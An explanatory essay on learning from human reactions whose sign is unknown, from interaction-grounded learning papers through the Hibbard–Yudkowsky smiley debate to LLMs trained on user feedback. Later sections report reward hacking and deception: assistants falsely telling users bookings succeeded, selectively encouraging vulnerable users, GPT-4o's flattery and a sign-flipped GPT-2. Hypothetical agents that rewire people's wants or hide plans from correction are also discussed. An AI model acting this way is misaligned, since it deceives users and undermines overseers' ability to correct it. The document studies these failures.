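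The check works only for cues that followed random actions. Once the robot puts 90 per cent of its cups in the right place, the teacher smiles most of the time, and the check would lead the robot to conclude that smiles mean disapproval and unlearn what it had learned. A competent robot has to keep acting at random now and then, or give extra weight to the actions it rarely takes, to estimate which cues would have followed random actions.

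Xie and colleagues also assume that the teacher's signals stay the same. They mention that a teacher might adjust her signals to help the learner, as the players with unmarked buttons did, but leave this for later work.

### Why sorting the cues isn't enough

Xie and colleagues prove that no method that uses only the cues can work in general. For example, sorting the faces into smiles and frowns and assuming that the rarer kind means approval would work for the 0s and 1s, but not in every case.

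They imagine ten versions of the digit task. In version 3, a right guess brings a picture of a 3, and a wrong guess brings a picture of a random other digit. In version 7, a right guess brings a 7, and so on. Random guesses are right a tenth of the time, so a 3 appears a tenth of the time in version 3. The other nine digits share the remaining nine tenths equally, so each also appears a tenth of the time. The same is true in every version.

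A program that sorts the cues without considering its own actions therefore receives the same data in all ten versions and must arrive at the same decoder. That decoder gives some digit the lowest score. If that digit is 3, then in version 3 the decoder scores right guesses below wrong ones (or the same, if it scores all digits alike), and a policy that follows it can be wrong every time.

Interaction-grounded learning avoids this because it also uses the contexts and actions. In version 3, a program that learns to name digits can make a 3 appear every time, and no policy can produce any other digit as reliably. A collection of face photographs doesn't show which cue the learner can produce reliably but would rarely produce by chance.

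### Cues that depend on the action

A teacher's reaction often contains more than her evaluation. Suppose a person imagines a number, a computer guesses it from her brain activity, and a screen shows her the guess. Her brain then responds both to the number she sees and to whether it is correct. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback* (Xie, Saran and colleagues, 2022) shows that the original method can fail completely in such cases.

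A simplified version of one of their examples uses ten numbers. If the computer guesses wrongly, the cue is the number it guessed. If it guesses correctly, the cue is the next number up (or 1 after 10). A cue of 5 could then mean either a wrong 5 or a right 4. A computer that always guessed correctly would see all ten cues equally often, as would one that guessed at random, so no decoder that used only the cue could score it above random guessing. But a computer that always guessed 2 would be wrong, and so see a 2, nine times in ten. If its decoder treated a 2 as approval, its score would be 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

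The improved method learns a separate decoder for each action. For example, among the rounds in which the computer guessed 7, the brain's responses differ mostly by whether 7 matched the person's number. The program looks for a way to divide these responses into two groups that it can also predict from the earlier brain activity, when the person was imagining her number. If it finds one, the two groups are probably "match" and "mismatch".

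The learner still doesn't know which is which, because the reversed reading fits the data equally well. To choose between them, it needs a *baseline policy* for each action, and it must already know whether that policy's results are mostly good or mostly bad. Knowing only that they are mostly one or the other isn't enough.

For example, if the person imagines 7, 8 or 9 equally often, a random guess of 7 is right a third of the time. If the decoder counts two thirds of the responses to a guess of 7 as matches, it must have swapped matches and mismatches, so the program reverses its output. The program has to repeat this check for every number, because the decoder could have read the responses to 7 correctly and swapped those to 8.

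Xie and colleagues tried this number-guessing task with software that simulates brain scans based on real recordings. The new program guessed 89.1 per cent of the numbers correctly with 1 per cent noise, and 64.3 per cent with 10 per cent noise. The original method stayed at about a third, the same as random guessing.

They also compared the two methods on 271 standard classification tasks, in which the cue consisted of the program's answer and whether it was right. The new method averaged 35.7 per cent accuracy, the old one 15.7 per cent, and a program that could see the reward 58.0 per cent. The new method averaged 50.1 per cent on the 83 largest tasks, so it apparently needs a lot of data. The researchers used only tasks for which the assumption about random actions was true, namely those with at least three possible answers, none of which was correct more than half the time.

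### People who signal differently

Websites that recommend articles or pictures learn from clicks, likes and the time people spend on a page, but people use these signals in different ways. *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of online news in which people clicked on articles they strongly disliked 15 per cent of the time. Maghakian and colleagues wanted a program that could learn what each person's signals mean. They assume that each person reacts the same way to everything she likes, but that somebody else may react differently.

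Their program uses the person's reaction to infer which action it took. Suppose it shows Amira one of ten articles at random, and only one of them interests her. If she reacts as she does to things she likes, the probability that it showed her that article rises from 0.1 to 1. If she reacts with indifference, that article is ruled out, and the probability of each of the others rises only to about 0.11. The program counts a reaction as approval when it more than doubles the probability of the action the program took, whether the reaction is a click, a comment or a long pause.

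The rule works only if Amira is uninterested in most articles. If she liked eight of the ten, a happy reaction would raise the probability of each of those eight to only 0.125, while an unhappy one would raise the probability of each of the other two to 0.5. The program would then mistake her displeasure for approval, just as the robot did when most places for a cup were right.

In one simulation, 100 users expressed themselves with 100 words. Half the words meant something good and half meant something bad, but half the users reversed every meaning. Maghakian and colleagues' program separated the good words from the bad and the two groups of users from each other, without any advance information that some users reversed the meanings.

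The program did worse on records from a real service that recommends images to hundreds of millions of people. It increased dislikes by about a third and slightly reduced likes compared with the system already in use, which followed a formula engineers had designed by hand. People ignore most of what a website shows them, so a strong dislike can be as rare as a strong like. Either reaction gave the program strong evidence of which image it had shown, but the program had no way to tell the two reactions apart.

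Maghakian and colleagues solved this by giving the hidden reward three possible values, −1, 0 and 1, and telling the program about one signal that is definitely negative, such as the "angry" reaction in a simulation of Facebook news. The program still had to learn from experience which other strong reactions were negative. On the image service, this version did about as well as the engineers' formula. Assuming that people are indifferent to most images lets the program separate strong reactions from indifference, but a person had to supply the sign of at least one strong reaction.

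### Proofs, and tasks with several steps

Maghakian and colleagues did not prove that their method would learn a good policy. In *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024) proved this for a similar method with binary rewards. They assumed that in any context, the available actions have an average chance of success below one half, and at least one action is fairly likely to succeed.

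Suppose a program can give a user any of five answers. The best satisfies her 90 per cent of the time, and the other four satisfy her 10 per cent of the time each. These chances add up to 1.3, well below 2.5. In the reversed reading, each chance p becomes 1 − p and the total is 3.7, so the assumption rules that reading out.

If the program picks an answer at random and she is satisfied, the probability that it picked the best one is 0.9/1.3, or about 0.69. If she isn't satisfied, the probability is 0.1/3.7, or about 0.03. The program counts her reaction as reward only if it implies a probability of at least 0.69 for the answer the program gave. When a poorer answer satisfies her, its probability is only about 0.08, so the program doesn't count her reaction as reward. This mistake is harmless, because it makes poor answers look worse and doesn't affect the best one.

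A sharp cutoff causes a different problem, because the program has to estimate these probabilities and a tiny error near 0.69 can change a reward from 1 to 0. Zhang and colleagues replaced the cutoff with a gradual slope and tested the program on a version of the digit task in which the cue depended on the context as well as the answer. The program saw a picture of the next digit up after a right answer and the next digit down after a wrong one, so a 5 meant "right" if the original digit was a 4 and "wrong" if it was a 6. Accuracy was 90.3 per cent with the slope and 89.4 per cent with the sharp cutoff. With only four runs of each, that difference could be chance.

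They also tested it on written reactions. For each of 20,000 questions, the program chose among five answers, one from a large language model and four from a much smaller one, then read a reply from a simulated user. It learned to prefer the better answers without ever seeing a reward. However, the researchers had told the simulated users whether to be satisfied, so none of them hid dissatisfaction out of politeness. The program was also built on a language model already trained on a great deal of text, so it didn't have to learn from scratch what people's reactions look like.

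In all of this work, each action gets its own reaction. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) considers tasks in which the learner takes several steps and sees only one reaction at the end, as when an assistant asks a few questions before booking a table.

If the learner reaches a state where every action gets the same reaction, it can't tell whether the person is always pleased there or always displeased, so it can't decide whether to go there again. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the designer has to supply the value of such a state. They suggest zero for a state where an assistant can only reply "I don't know". In all other states, they keep the assumption that most actions fail.

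In a simulated task with three steps and five possible actions at each, the cue had its usual meaning in about 70 per cent of attempts and the opposite meaning in the rest. The program could see which kind of attempt it was in, but not how that affected the cue's meaning. It reached a success rate of about 70 per cent. The best possible policy would reach 72.9 per cent, because each of the three correct actions had a 90 per cent chance of working. On two-step restaurant and film bookings, the program reached 95 per cent.

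Zhang and colleagues mention work by Xu and colleagues (2025) on learning from comments in ordinary language, which changes a different assumption. Its guarantee assumes that the learner has access to a reliable check of what a signal means, so the learner no longer has to discover the sign for itself.

### The same problem in reading what people want

Armstrong and Mindermann studied how to infer what a person wants from what she does, where the same behavior can also fit opposite goals. If Nora catches the 8.05 train every morning, she may want to catch it and be good at doing so, or she may want to miss it and be so bad at acting on her wishes that she catches it every time.

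As before, neither description is much simpler than the other. In the digit experiment, for example, the reversed decoder is the correct one with the sign of every parameter flipped.

A preference for simplicity could even favour a different mistake. We can describe anybody as perfectly rational and wanting only to do exactly what she does. Under this description, if Nora leaves her bag on the train, she wanted to leave it there, so she makes no errors that need explaining.

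An observer could rule out the reversed description of Nora by using the assumption about random actions. Somebody who wandered around town at random would rarely catch the 8.05. If Nora wanted to miss it, she would be doing far worse than chance, so the observer can reasonably infer that she wants to catch it. But this inference relies on an assumption about how well people pursue their goals, which Armstrong and Mindermann say observation can't supply. The assumption is also sometimes false, as with a smoker who sincerely wants to stop but lights a cigarette every morning. He is doing worse than chance, so the observer would wrongly infer that he wants to smoke.

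Asking him what he wants wouldn't settle the question, because speaking is also behaviour, and a man who was perfectly bad at getting what he wanted would be just as bad at telling us about it. To believe him, we have to assume that what he says is a better guide to his wishes than what he smokes. That is probably true, but we can't learn it from his behaviour.

Another reply is that two people can behave identically for different reasons, so we should look at how their brains reach decisions. This could expose some false descriptions, such as the one in which nobody makes mistakes, but it is less useful for finding the sign. If we found a circuit that picks whichever of the smoker's options has the highest value of some quantity, we could equally say that it picks the option with the lowest value of the negative of that quantity. We would still have to decide which of the two quantities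 represents what he wants.

A more practical reply is that the learner does need an assumption, but it can be a modest one. In the digit experiment, the only assumption needed was that random guesses are usually wrong, which anyone who sets a question with ten possible answers can work out beforehand.

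## Hibbard's proposal to build in the recognition of human happiness

In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison proposed building the recognition of human happiness into machines to make them safe even if they became far more intelligent than people. Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build what those machines had learned into more capable machines as innate values. The more capable machines would receive positive reward when people were happy and negative reward when people were unhappy.

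Hibbard's simple machines would do roughly what Cui and colleagues' network did when it estimated rewards from the faces of people watching a taxi. Building in the result would work like Kismet's table, which gave approval a positive value. Because the designer sets the sign correctly, the machine never has to rule out the reversed reading, but this leaves open whether the right sign is enough.

Hibbard preferred values to rules because rules need interpretation. He worried that a machine governed by rules like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to injure people, would look for loopholes like a super-intelligent lawyer. He wanted the machine to love people instead, as a mother loves her children.

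Hibbard also added some precautions. The machine's values would include predictions of people's future happiness, health and wealth, and it would have no interests of its own. It also wouldn't aim at a single number such as average happiness. If eight people rate their happiness at 8 out of 10 and two rate theirs at 2, the average is 6.8, and a machine could raise it to 8 by killing the two unhappy people. In a 2006 email, Hibbard suggested counting the dead as maximally unhappy. If each dead person counts as 0, killing those two lowers the average to 6.4.

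### Tiny smiling faces

In a 2006 draft book chapter, Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, asked whether such a machine would fill the galaxy with molecule-sized pictures of smiley faces. If its recogniser counted those pictures as smiles, the machine would get far more reward from making them than from making people happy. He developed the argument in a 2008 essay, *Magical Categories*.

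He illustrates it with a story about the US Army that may not be true and that he has never traced to a source. Researchers train a neural network on 50 photos of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 photos of trees alone. It then classifies another 100 photos correctly, but does no better than chance in the Pentagon's tests. The network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, because the researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days.

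Examples leave this kind of gap because things can be sorted in so many ways. With just four pixels, each black or white, there are 16 possible pictures and 65,536 ways to divide them into smiles and non-smiles. If a teacher labels ten of the pictures, 64 of those ways still agree with every label, and they differ about the other six pictures. For black-and-white pictures 256 pixels wide and high, there are 2 to the power of 65,536 possible pictures, so nobody could label more than a minute fraction. The learner has to generalise to the rest, and it may do so differently from its teacher.

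Hibbard's simple machines might learn from photos of smiles, frowns, cats and cars. If none of the photos shows a molecular smiley face, a machine could learn either the category "a smiling human face" or "anything shaped like a smiling face" and still sort every photo correctly.

Mistakes about odd scenes would hardly matter in a camera that takes a picture when people smile, since people rarely point it at such scenes. But a powerful machine can create odd scenes itself, and its reward gives it a reason to look for them. Suppose its recogniser judges 999,999 scenes out of a million correctly and scores the remaining one far too high. The machine would get the most reward by producing that one scene over and over.

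### Telling things apart and classing them together

Hibbard (2006) replied by email that anyone who could build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than any person, and that pictures of smiley faces certainly wouldn't fool it. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by imagining a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not to tell a smiley from a human face.

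Yudkowsky (2006) answered that telling two pictures apart is trivial, because a computer only has to check whether their pixels differ. The difficulty is whether it puts them in the same class. In his later example, somebody sorting artworks could know that the *Mona Lisa* is only paint and still count her as smiling. Likewise, a machine could detect every difference between a molecular picture and a human face, yet give reward for both. A much larger network trained on the same tank photos could still have learned to sort them by the weather.

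The two assumptions also needn't conflict if they apply to different parts of the machine. In Hibbard's 2001 plan, the recogniser comes from relatively simple machines and then stays fixed. The rest of the machine could later learn exactly what people mean by happiness without changing what the recogniser rewards. Similarly, the household robot could understand its teacher's disapproval without treating it as a penalty for putting cups on the floor.

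By then Hibbard had given up the fixed recogniser. In 2004 he proposed that the machine keep learning to recognise people and their happiness, and that people's agreement reinforce this learning. Yudkowsky thought the same problem would recur with the agreement signal, and that the machine would make tiny molecular loudspeakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" instead of the smiling faces.

Hibbard replied that people constantly depend on agreeing about what belongs in a category, and usually do agree. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn the same categories if it were rewarded for agreeing with people, who are nearly unanimous that a molecular smiley isn't a human being. This answers the original example well. A machine that kept asking people about unfamiliar cases would be much better placed than one with a fixed set of photos, just as a teacher could label the six remaining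 four-pixel pictures. Hibbard's answer is also easier to believe now than it was in 2006, because language models plausibly get an early grasp of ordinary concepts from human writing.

Hibbard's proposal works less well where people haven't yet formed a view. Yudkowsky imagines training a machine on pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece, then asking it whether switching off a brain-damaged patient's life support is murder. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, so the pictures can't contain the answer. Hibbard claimed only that a machine would match human opinion where there was a consensus, and a superintelligent machine could create many situations where there wasn't one.

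Even a machine that has learned every human category might not be safe. In the comments on *Magical Categories*, Shane Legg argued that a superintelligent machine must be good at forming abstractions, so it wouldn't mistake smiling faces for happy people by accident. But he added that it could still try to turn the world into happy faces if that were its goal.

### If the recogniser makes no mistakes

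Yudkowsky's essay also considers a machine whose recogniser accepts every human expression that Hibbard would call a smile and rejects everything else. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing its programmers, so it appears to work. Once it becomes powerful enough, it could wire people's faces into permanent smiles and copy those faces.

The recogniser correctly classifies these faces as human and smiling, but the smiles no longer depend on whether anybody is happy. Interaction-grounded learning rules this out by assuming that a teacher's face depends only on her evaluation, which is reasonable if the robot can only move cups but not if it can operate on her face.

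Suppose an act of kindness makes somebody smile for ten minutes in an hour, and an operation would make her smile for all sixty. Until the machine can perform the operation, kindness is the best policy whether the reward is for smiles or for happiness, so the machine's training record would be the same in both cases. Once it can operate, a machine rewarded for smiles would earn six times as much reward from the operation as from kindness.

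Hibbard wanted the machine to value happiness, and smiles were only part of his evidence for it. A perfect recogniser of happiness wouldn't count a surgically fixed smile as happiness. Drugs, which Yudkowsky had raised in 2003, are a harder case. Hibbard (2003) answered that an intelligent machine would build a model of the world in which happiness goes with things like family life, freedom and meaningful work, and unhappiness with things like loneliness and drug addiction. He compared the machine to a baby, whose love for its mother starts with warmth, milk and smiles and grows into something much richer. He wrote that he loved to hear happiness in his wife's voice but never thought of drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

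A model of what makes people happy doesn't by itself change what the machine is rewarded for. If a drug produced more signs of happiness than family life did, an accurate model would predict that. Hibbard's feelings for his wife presumably involved more than the sound of her voice, and may have drawn on the kind of inherited social instincts Byrnes describes.

Still, learned values can sometimes outweigh a larger reward. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes points out that many people avoid trying a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, even though taking it would be rewarding. A machine that had spent years promoting friendship and freedom might likewise come to value them and refuse to replace them with a drug. But Hibbard's plan gives no reason to be confident that it would, and Byrnes uses the example of addiction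 to show how hard it is to predict an agent's goals from its reward.

### The error Hibbard accepted

By 2008 Hibbard had replaced happiness with "long-term life satisfaction", which the machine would learn to recognise. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he acknowledged that such a machine would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. This problem doesn't depend on fake smiles or drugs. Hibbard described it as one case of a general problem with reinforcement learning that Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey had already identified.

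Suppose Rosa wants ten things from life and has six of them. The machine could help her get the other four, which might take years. It could also alter her brain so that she stops wanting them. She would then be satisfied, and a perfect recogniser would correctly classify her as satisfied.

The table shows which ways of getting reward remain open as the recogniser improves.

| What the machine does | Reward for smiles, imperfectly recognised | Reward for human smiles, perfectly recognised | Reward for life satisfaction, perfectly recognised |
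|---|---|---|---|
| Makes molecular smiley faces | May work | Fails | Fails |
| Fixes people's faces in a smile | Works | Works | Fails |
| Gives people a drug that makes them smile | Works | Works | Depends on whether drugged contentment counts |
| Changes what people want | Works if they smile more | Works if they smile more | Works |

Hibbard wrote that his admission made the smiley-face argument moot. That is reasonable for his own plan, since he had withdrawn it in favour of a newer design. He still thought the argument was mistaken, and it does depend on a flaw in the recogniser that better training might remove. But Yudkowsky's example of the wired faces already assumed a perfect recogniser, and the error Hibbard accepted is closer to that example than to the molecular smileys.

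Changing what somebody wants isn't always wrong. People try to become less envious, and in his original column Hibbard hoped that human minds moving into machines would unlearn their selfish emotions. He imagined they would accept this in exchange for greater intelligence and an indefinite life. But the reward of Rosa's machine depends only on how satisfied she is afterwards, so it can change what she wants without her agreement.

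### Rewards from the world and from users

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton propose a more flexible source of reward. (Sutton also worked on the program that learned to read a user's face from button presses.) They expect future agents to learn mainly from the results of their own actions and to rely less on human examples and judgements.

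They want rewards to come from the consequences of an action. For example, an expert can judge a cake recipe by reading it, but someone who eats the cake can report whether it tastes good. An agent that learns only from the expert can't get credit for a recipe that is better than the expert realises. Other rewards could come from measurements, such as exam results for a language tutor or carbon dioxide levels for a program working on global warming.

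A neural network would combine such measurements into a single reward to suit the user's goal, and the user's feedback would adjust the combination. Suppose Leo asks an agent to improve his fitness, and the network gives steps a weight of 0.7 and sleep a weight of 0.3. The agent gets him walking until midnight, and he complains that he is exhausted. The network might then change the weights to 0.4 and 0.6. Between complaints, the agent could learn from thousands of measurements of Leo's steps and sleep.

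Silver and Sutton suggest that an agent could also recognise when its behaviour was causing concern or distress, and change course. If a machine told to make paperclips started to use up the Earth's resources, people's concern could change its reward before it went too far. This is closer to Hibbard's 2004 proposal than to his fixed recogniser, because people can keep correcting the machine. That is a clear advantage over a fixed reward, which would stay wrong however much people complained. Silver and Sutton compare this to the way people revise the goals they set each other when they see somebody gaming them. They admit that their approach increases some risks and doesn't guarantee perfect alignment.

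Byrnes objects that an agent pursuing any of these rewards could get it in a way nobody wants. If a tracker on Leo's wrist counts his steps, the agent could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. It could also force him to exercise and prevent him from switching it off. If the reward includes signs of happiness and distress, the agent could force people to show more happiness, or modify them so that they do. Hibbard had conceded much the same thirteen years earlier.

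Byrnes argues that adjusting the weights doesn't help if every available combination leads a powerful agent to do something dangerous. He calls the range of choices a "100-dimensional snake pit", though he admits that the proposal is vague and that he may have misunderstood how the adjustment would work. If users' satisfaction is the ultimate goal, the agent can interfere with their satisfaction or with how they report it.

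He agrees that engineers can correct today's agents by watching what they do, changing the reward and trying again, and he expects this to keep working for a while. The disagreement is about agents that can predict the correction. Such an agent, if it were pursuing the wrong goal, could hide its plans until nobody could stop it. In the paperclip example, people's distress changes the reward in time only if the agent hasn't already learned to hide the cause of that distress or suppress the signs of it.

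Byrnes claims that every combination is dangerous, but he supports this with examples, not a proof, and the examples assume an agent powerful enough to overrule its users. His own point about addictive drugs also means that an agent might not pursue its reward in the ways he describes. He grants that the gap between reward and learned values could by chance cancel out the flaws in the reward, but he sees no reason to expect it.

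Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, now uses the essay as its guide and trains agents without human data, according to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. Byrnes thinks much of the apparent kindness of current language models comes from the human writing they learn from, which such agents wouldn't have. He believes some reward could probably make a powerful agent care about people, since people sometimes care about each other, but he hasn't found one.

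## Language models that learn from users' reactions

A language model learns by predicting the next word in an enormous amount of text, including many conversations in which somebody writes "perfect, thanks" and moves on, or writes "no, the other one" and asks again. A model trained on this text can usually tell which message came from a satisfied person. It learns whether words are positive or negative from how people who already know their meaning use them, so nobody has to pair "perfect" with a reward, give the model a list of possible tasks, or assume that random answers usually fail.

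But recognising approval doesn't make a model seek it, just as reading a frown correctly didn't make the household robot avoid one. Somebody has to write a program that changes the model in response to each reaction, and the program must specify which reactions count as positive reward and which as negative.

### From "good" to a number

In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024) trained a model on the reactions of people playing a game with it. Both players see the same ten abstract shapes, in different orders. The person knows which three to five shapes are targets and describes them in messages like "select two men". Only the model can select or deselect shapes. The pair win when the model has selected all the targets and nothing else, and lose if they haven't done so after 20 turns. People naturally write things like "good" or "try again" as they play,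 though nobody asks them for a rating.

After each round of games, the original model, without any of this training, rereads the conversations and labels each reaction positive, neutral or negative. Its instructions include hints that negative feedback often contains words like "no" and "undo", and that positive feedback often contains "good" or "yes" or moves on to the next stage.

A few lines of ordinary code then convert the label to a reward R, which is 1 for positive, 0 for neutral and −0.1 for negative. The training program changes the model's parameters in proportion to

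c × R × ∇log P(a | x)

Here P(a | x) is the probability that the model takes action a in situation x, and ∇log P(a | x) is the direction of change in the parameters that makes the action more likely. The parameters move in that direction when R is positive and in the opposite direction when R is negative.

Suppose the model selects shape F and the person replies "good". The reward is 1, and the model becomes more likely to select F in similar situations. If the person replies "no, undo that", the reward is −0.1, so the update is a tenth as strong and makes the model less likely to select F. The factor c is 1 except after criticism, when it is the action's current probability divided by its probability during the game. For example, if the probability was 0.2 during the game and is now 0.05, c is 0.25, so criticism has less effect as the model becomes less likely to repeat the mistake.

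If a programmer set the reward to −1 for positive reactions and 0.1 for negative ones, the model would still correctly label "good" as positive, but it would learn to avoid whatever the user had called good. Kismet's table of responses had the same weakness.

The version that worked best used no numbers. It kept the actions that had drawn a positive reaction, threw away the rest, and trained the model to imitate the ones it had kept. In this version the sign lies in which pile the designer keeps. Over six rounds of games with paid online workers, the model's success rate rose from 31 to 82 per cent. The workers might simply have got better at describing shapes, so Chen and colleagues brought back the original model for the last round. It won 33 per cent of its games, which rules out that explanation for most of the gain. (Pairs of people always won.)

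Versions that also learned from criticism did worse. Chen and colleagues think this is because criticism carries less information when there are many possible actions. There are 582 ways to choose three, four or five shapes out of ten. If the model had to pick the whole set at once, "yes" would identify the right set, while "no" would leave 581 possibilities.

People who checked the labels found that more than 60 per cent were correct. Over 90 per cent of the reactions labelled positive were in fact positive or neutral, and this figure matters most for a program that learns only from those reactions. The game made reactions unusually easy to interpret, because each message followed a specific action and the players shared a single goal.

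### Reactions in ordinary conversations

Before language models could interpret reactions this well, designers often chose the signals by hand. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) treated a user leaving the conversation as a sign that the last reply was probably poor. But a user may also leave because they got what they needed. The paper's sentiment classifiers also struggled with very short messages, and even a person can find "ok" hard to interpret.

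In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) examined two large collections of conversations with chatbots. They labelled the user's messages in 109 conversations by hand and found that feedback was common, especially later in a conversation, but mostly negative. They then asked GPT-4o-mini, a fairly small OpenAI model, to sort the same messages into positive feedback, negative feedback and no feedback. It was right about 55 per cent of the time. Much of the difficulty was in detecting feedback at all, since the model found only 36 per cent of the messages that contained any.

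A model can correctly interpret praise as positive reward and still learn bad behavior from it. Liu and colleagues found that requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and that some users praised a chatbot for giving in to an improper request. A positive sign correctly reflects such a user's pleasure, but the developer, who is arguably also the teacher, would want a negative one.

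Complaints are ambiguous too. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, describe a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. A program that counted this correction as disapproval could learn to avoid good pasta recipes. When they had a model sort real complaints and corrections, it classified only 47.9 per cent as applicable to everyone who asked the same question.

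A learner can get more out of a complaint such as "it should be vegan" by using the words than by reducing them to a reward of −1. Liu and colleagues had a stronger model rewrite poor replies using the user's complaint, then trained on the rewrites. This helped on a test of short questions but not on one with longer, more realistic requests. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, also used rewrites, and in a second method judged replies with the help of the user's earlier conversations. Both methods beat strong alternatives at personalisation and at following instructions. It makes sense to store the vegan request in a record of that user's preferences, where it can improve her next recipe without changing everybody else's.

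Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that feedback looks less useful than it is because researchers use other language models to judge the results. They had a model add one mistake to each of a set of good answers. For example, it deleted the condition from a database command, so the command erased every user instead of only the inactive ones. Another model then revised each answer, with or without a simulated user's comment. They also tried this with comments from real conversations.

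| Revising model | Simulated comments: fixed without | Fixed with | Real comments: fixed without | Fixed with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 86.3% | 95.6% | 70% | 89% |
| Small | 42.7% | 77.9% | 26% | 53% |

They also looked at the real conversations in which only the revision that used the comment had fixed the problem. When asked which revision was better, a strong language model chose the fixed one in only 34 per cent of these cases for the large model and 54 per cent for the small one. Similarly, in Liu and colleagues' results, an automatic scorer preferred the reply that used the complaint over a fresh reply 48 per cent of the time when it could see the complaint, and 19 per cent when it couldn't.

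This is a good reason to distrust some of the earlier negative results. However, the figures for real comments are less reliable than the others, because people checking which problems had been fixed agreed only weakly with the automatic check. The experiment also gave the model the comment when it was revising, so it shows that users' comments contain information the model lacks, but not that training on them improves its next answer.

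### The reversed reward of 2019

In 2019 OpenAI trained a language model with the sign of its reward reversed, by accident. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, wanted GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages of fiction in a positive and happy way. People read four possible continuations and picked the happiest. The researchers used these choices to train a *reward model*, a network that scores text roughly as the people would. They then trained GPT-2 to increase

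R = r − β log(π/ρ)

Here r is the reward model's score, π is the probability that the model being trained gives to a continuation, and ρ is the probability that the original model gave it. The second term penalizes drifting from natural text, and β sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty, a model trained to sound positive wrote strings like "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". When the model was trained with both terms and 5,000 human choices, people preferred its continuations to the original's 88 per cent of the time.

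Then a change to the code flipped the sign of the reward. Reversing the whole of R would give −r + β log(π/ρ), which pays the model for moving away from natural text and should produce gibberish. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. The two reversals cancelled out for that term, so the model was in effect maximising

−r − β log(π/ρ)

Because the sign of its reward was flipped, the language model learned to write fluent text that people would hate. The human raters had been told to treat sexually explicit content as strongly negative. Suppose the reward model gave a happy continuation 2, a sad one −1 and an explicit one −4. Flipping the sign gives the explicit one the highest score, 4. The model soon wrote only explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and didn't discover the problem until it had finished.

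The bug reversed the reward, and its effect was worse because the reward model had learned people's preferences well enough to be a good guide to what they disliked most. Anyone reading the output could have recognised the reversal, since people knew what they had asked for. Ziegler and colleagues suggested giving everyone who labels text a way to stop the training, like the cord that workers can pull to halt a Toyota production line.

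Training examples can also reverse the sign of a learned reward. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) trained reward models on 1,000 pairs of medical or financial answers in which the harmful answer was marked as better. The models then tended to prefer harmful answers on general questions too. Reward models trained to prefer the politer of two sound medical answers did not, so the harmful content, rather than the training procedure, must have been responsible. Language models trained on the same pairs shifted much less.

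### When approval is the goal

A thumbs-up button leaves almost no doubt about which reaction is positive. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses. In the company's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also attributed the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback.

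Giving more weight to users' thumbs ratings can be enough to make a flattering reply score higher than an honest one, even if a thumbs-up always counts as positive. Suppose an honest reply to a bad business plan scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on thumbs, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If thumbs count for a fifth of the total, the honest reply scores 0.72 and the flattering one 0.58. If they count for half, the honest reply scores 0.60 and the flattering one 0.70.

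OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the company went ahead because of the users' response. Since these trials also counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses, they were poorly suited to detecting a model that had become too good at earning a thumbs-up. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release checked for flattery. Its account doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs data from that of the other changes, which included ways of using the model's memory of a user.

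Before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using other language models to play the users. In one test, a user asks an assistant to book a ticket and the booking system returns an error. Users tended to react badly when the assistant mentioned the error. After training, the assistant often told users that the booking had succeeded, so they sincerely approved of a booking that didn't exist.

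The researchers tried to stop this by having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The assistant stopped lying about bookings and started talking users out of them instead, for example by casting doubt on the weather at their destination.

In another set-up, users told a chatbot acting as a therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Most users gave good ratings to sensible advice, but 2 per cent gave good ratings to encouragement instead. A chatbot that always advised sensibly would please 98 per cent of users, while one that could tell the two kinds of user apart could please them all. The trained model learned to do roughly that, using hints about each user's character, and behaved well with nearly everybody. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

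Williams and colleagues simulated their users, partly for ethical reasons, and they admit that some of the reactions were unrealistic. The result about the 2 per cent matters because it requires only a few people to reward harmful replies. Users have praised chatbots for giving in to improper requests, which suggests that some people do. OpenAI's episode shows that a milder version can happen with real feedback, though nobody has shown that GPT-4o picked out vulnerable users.

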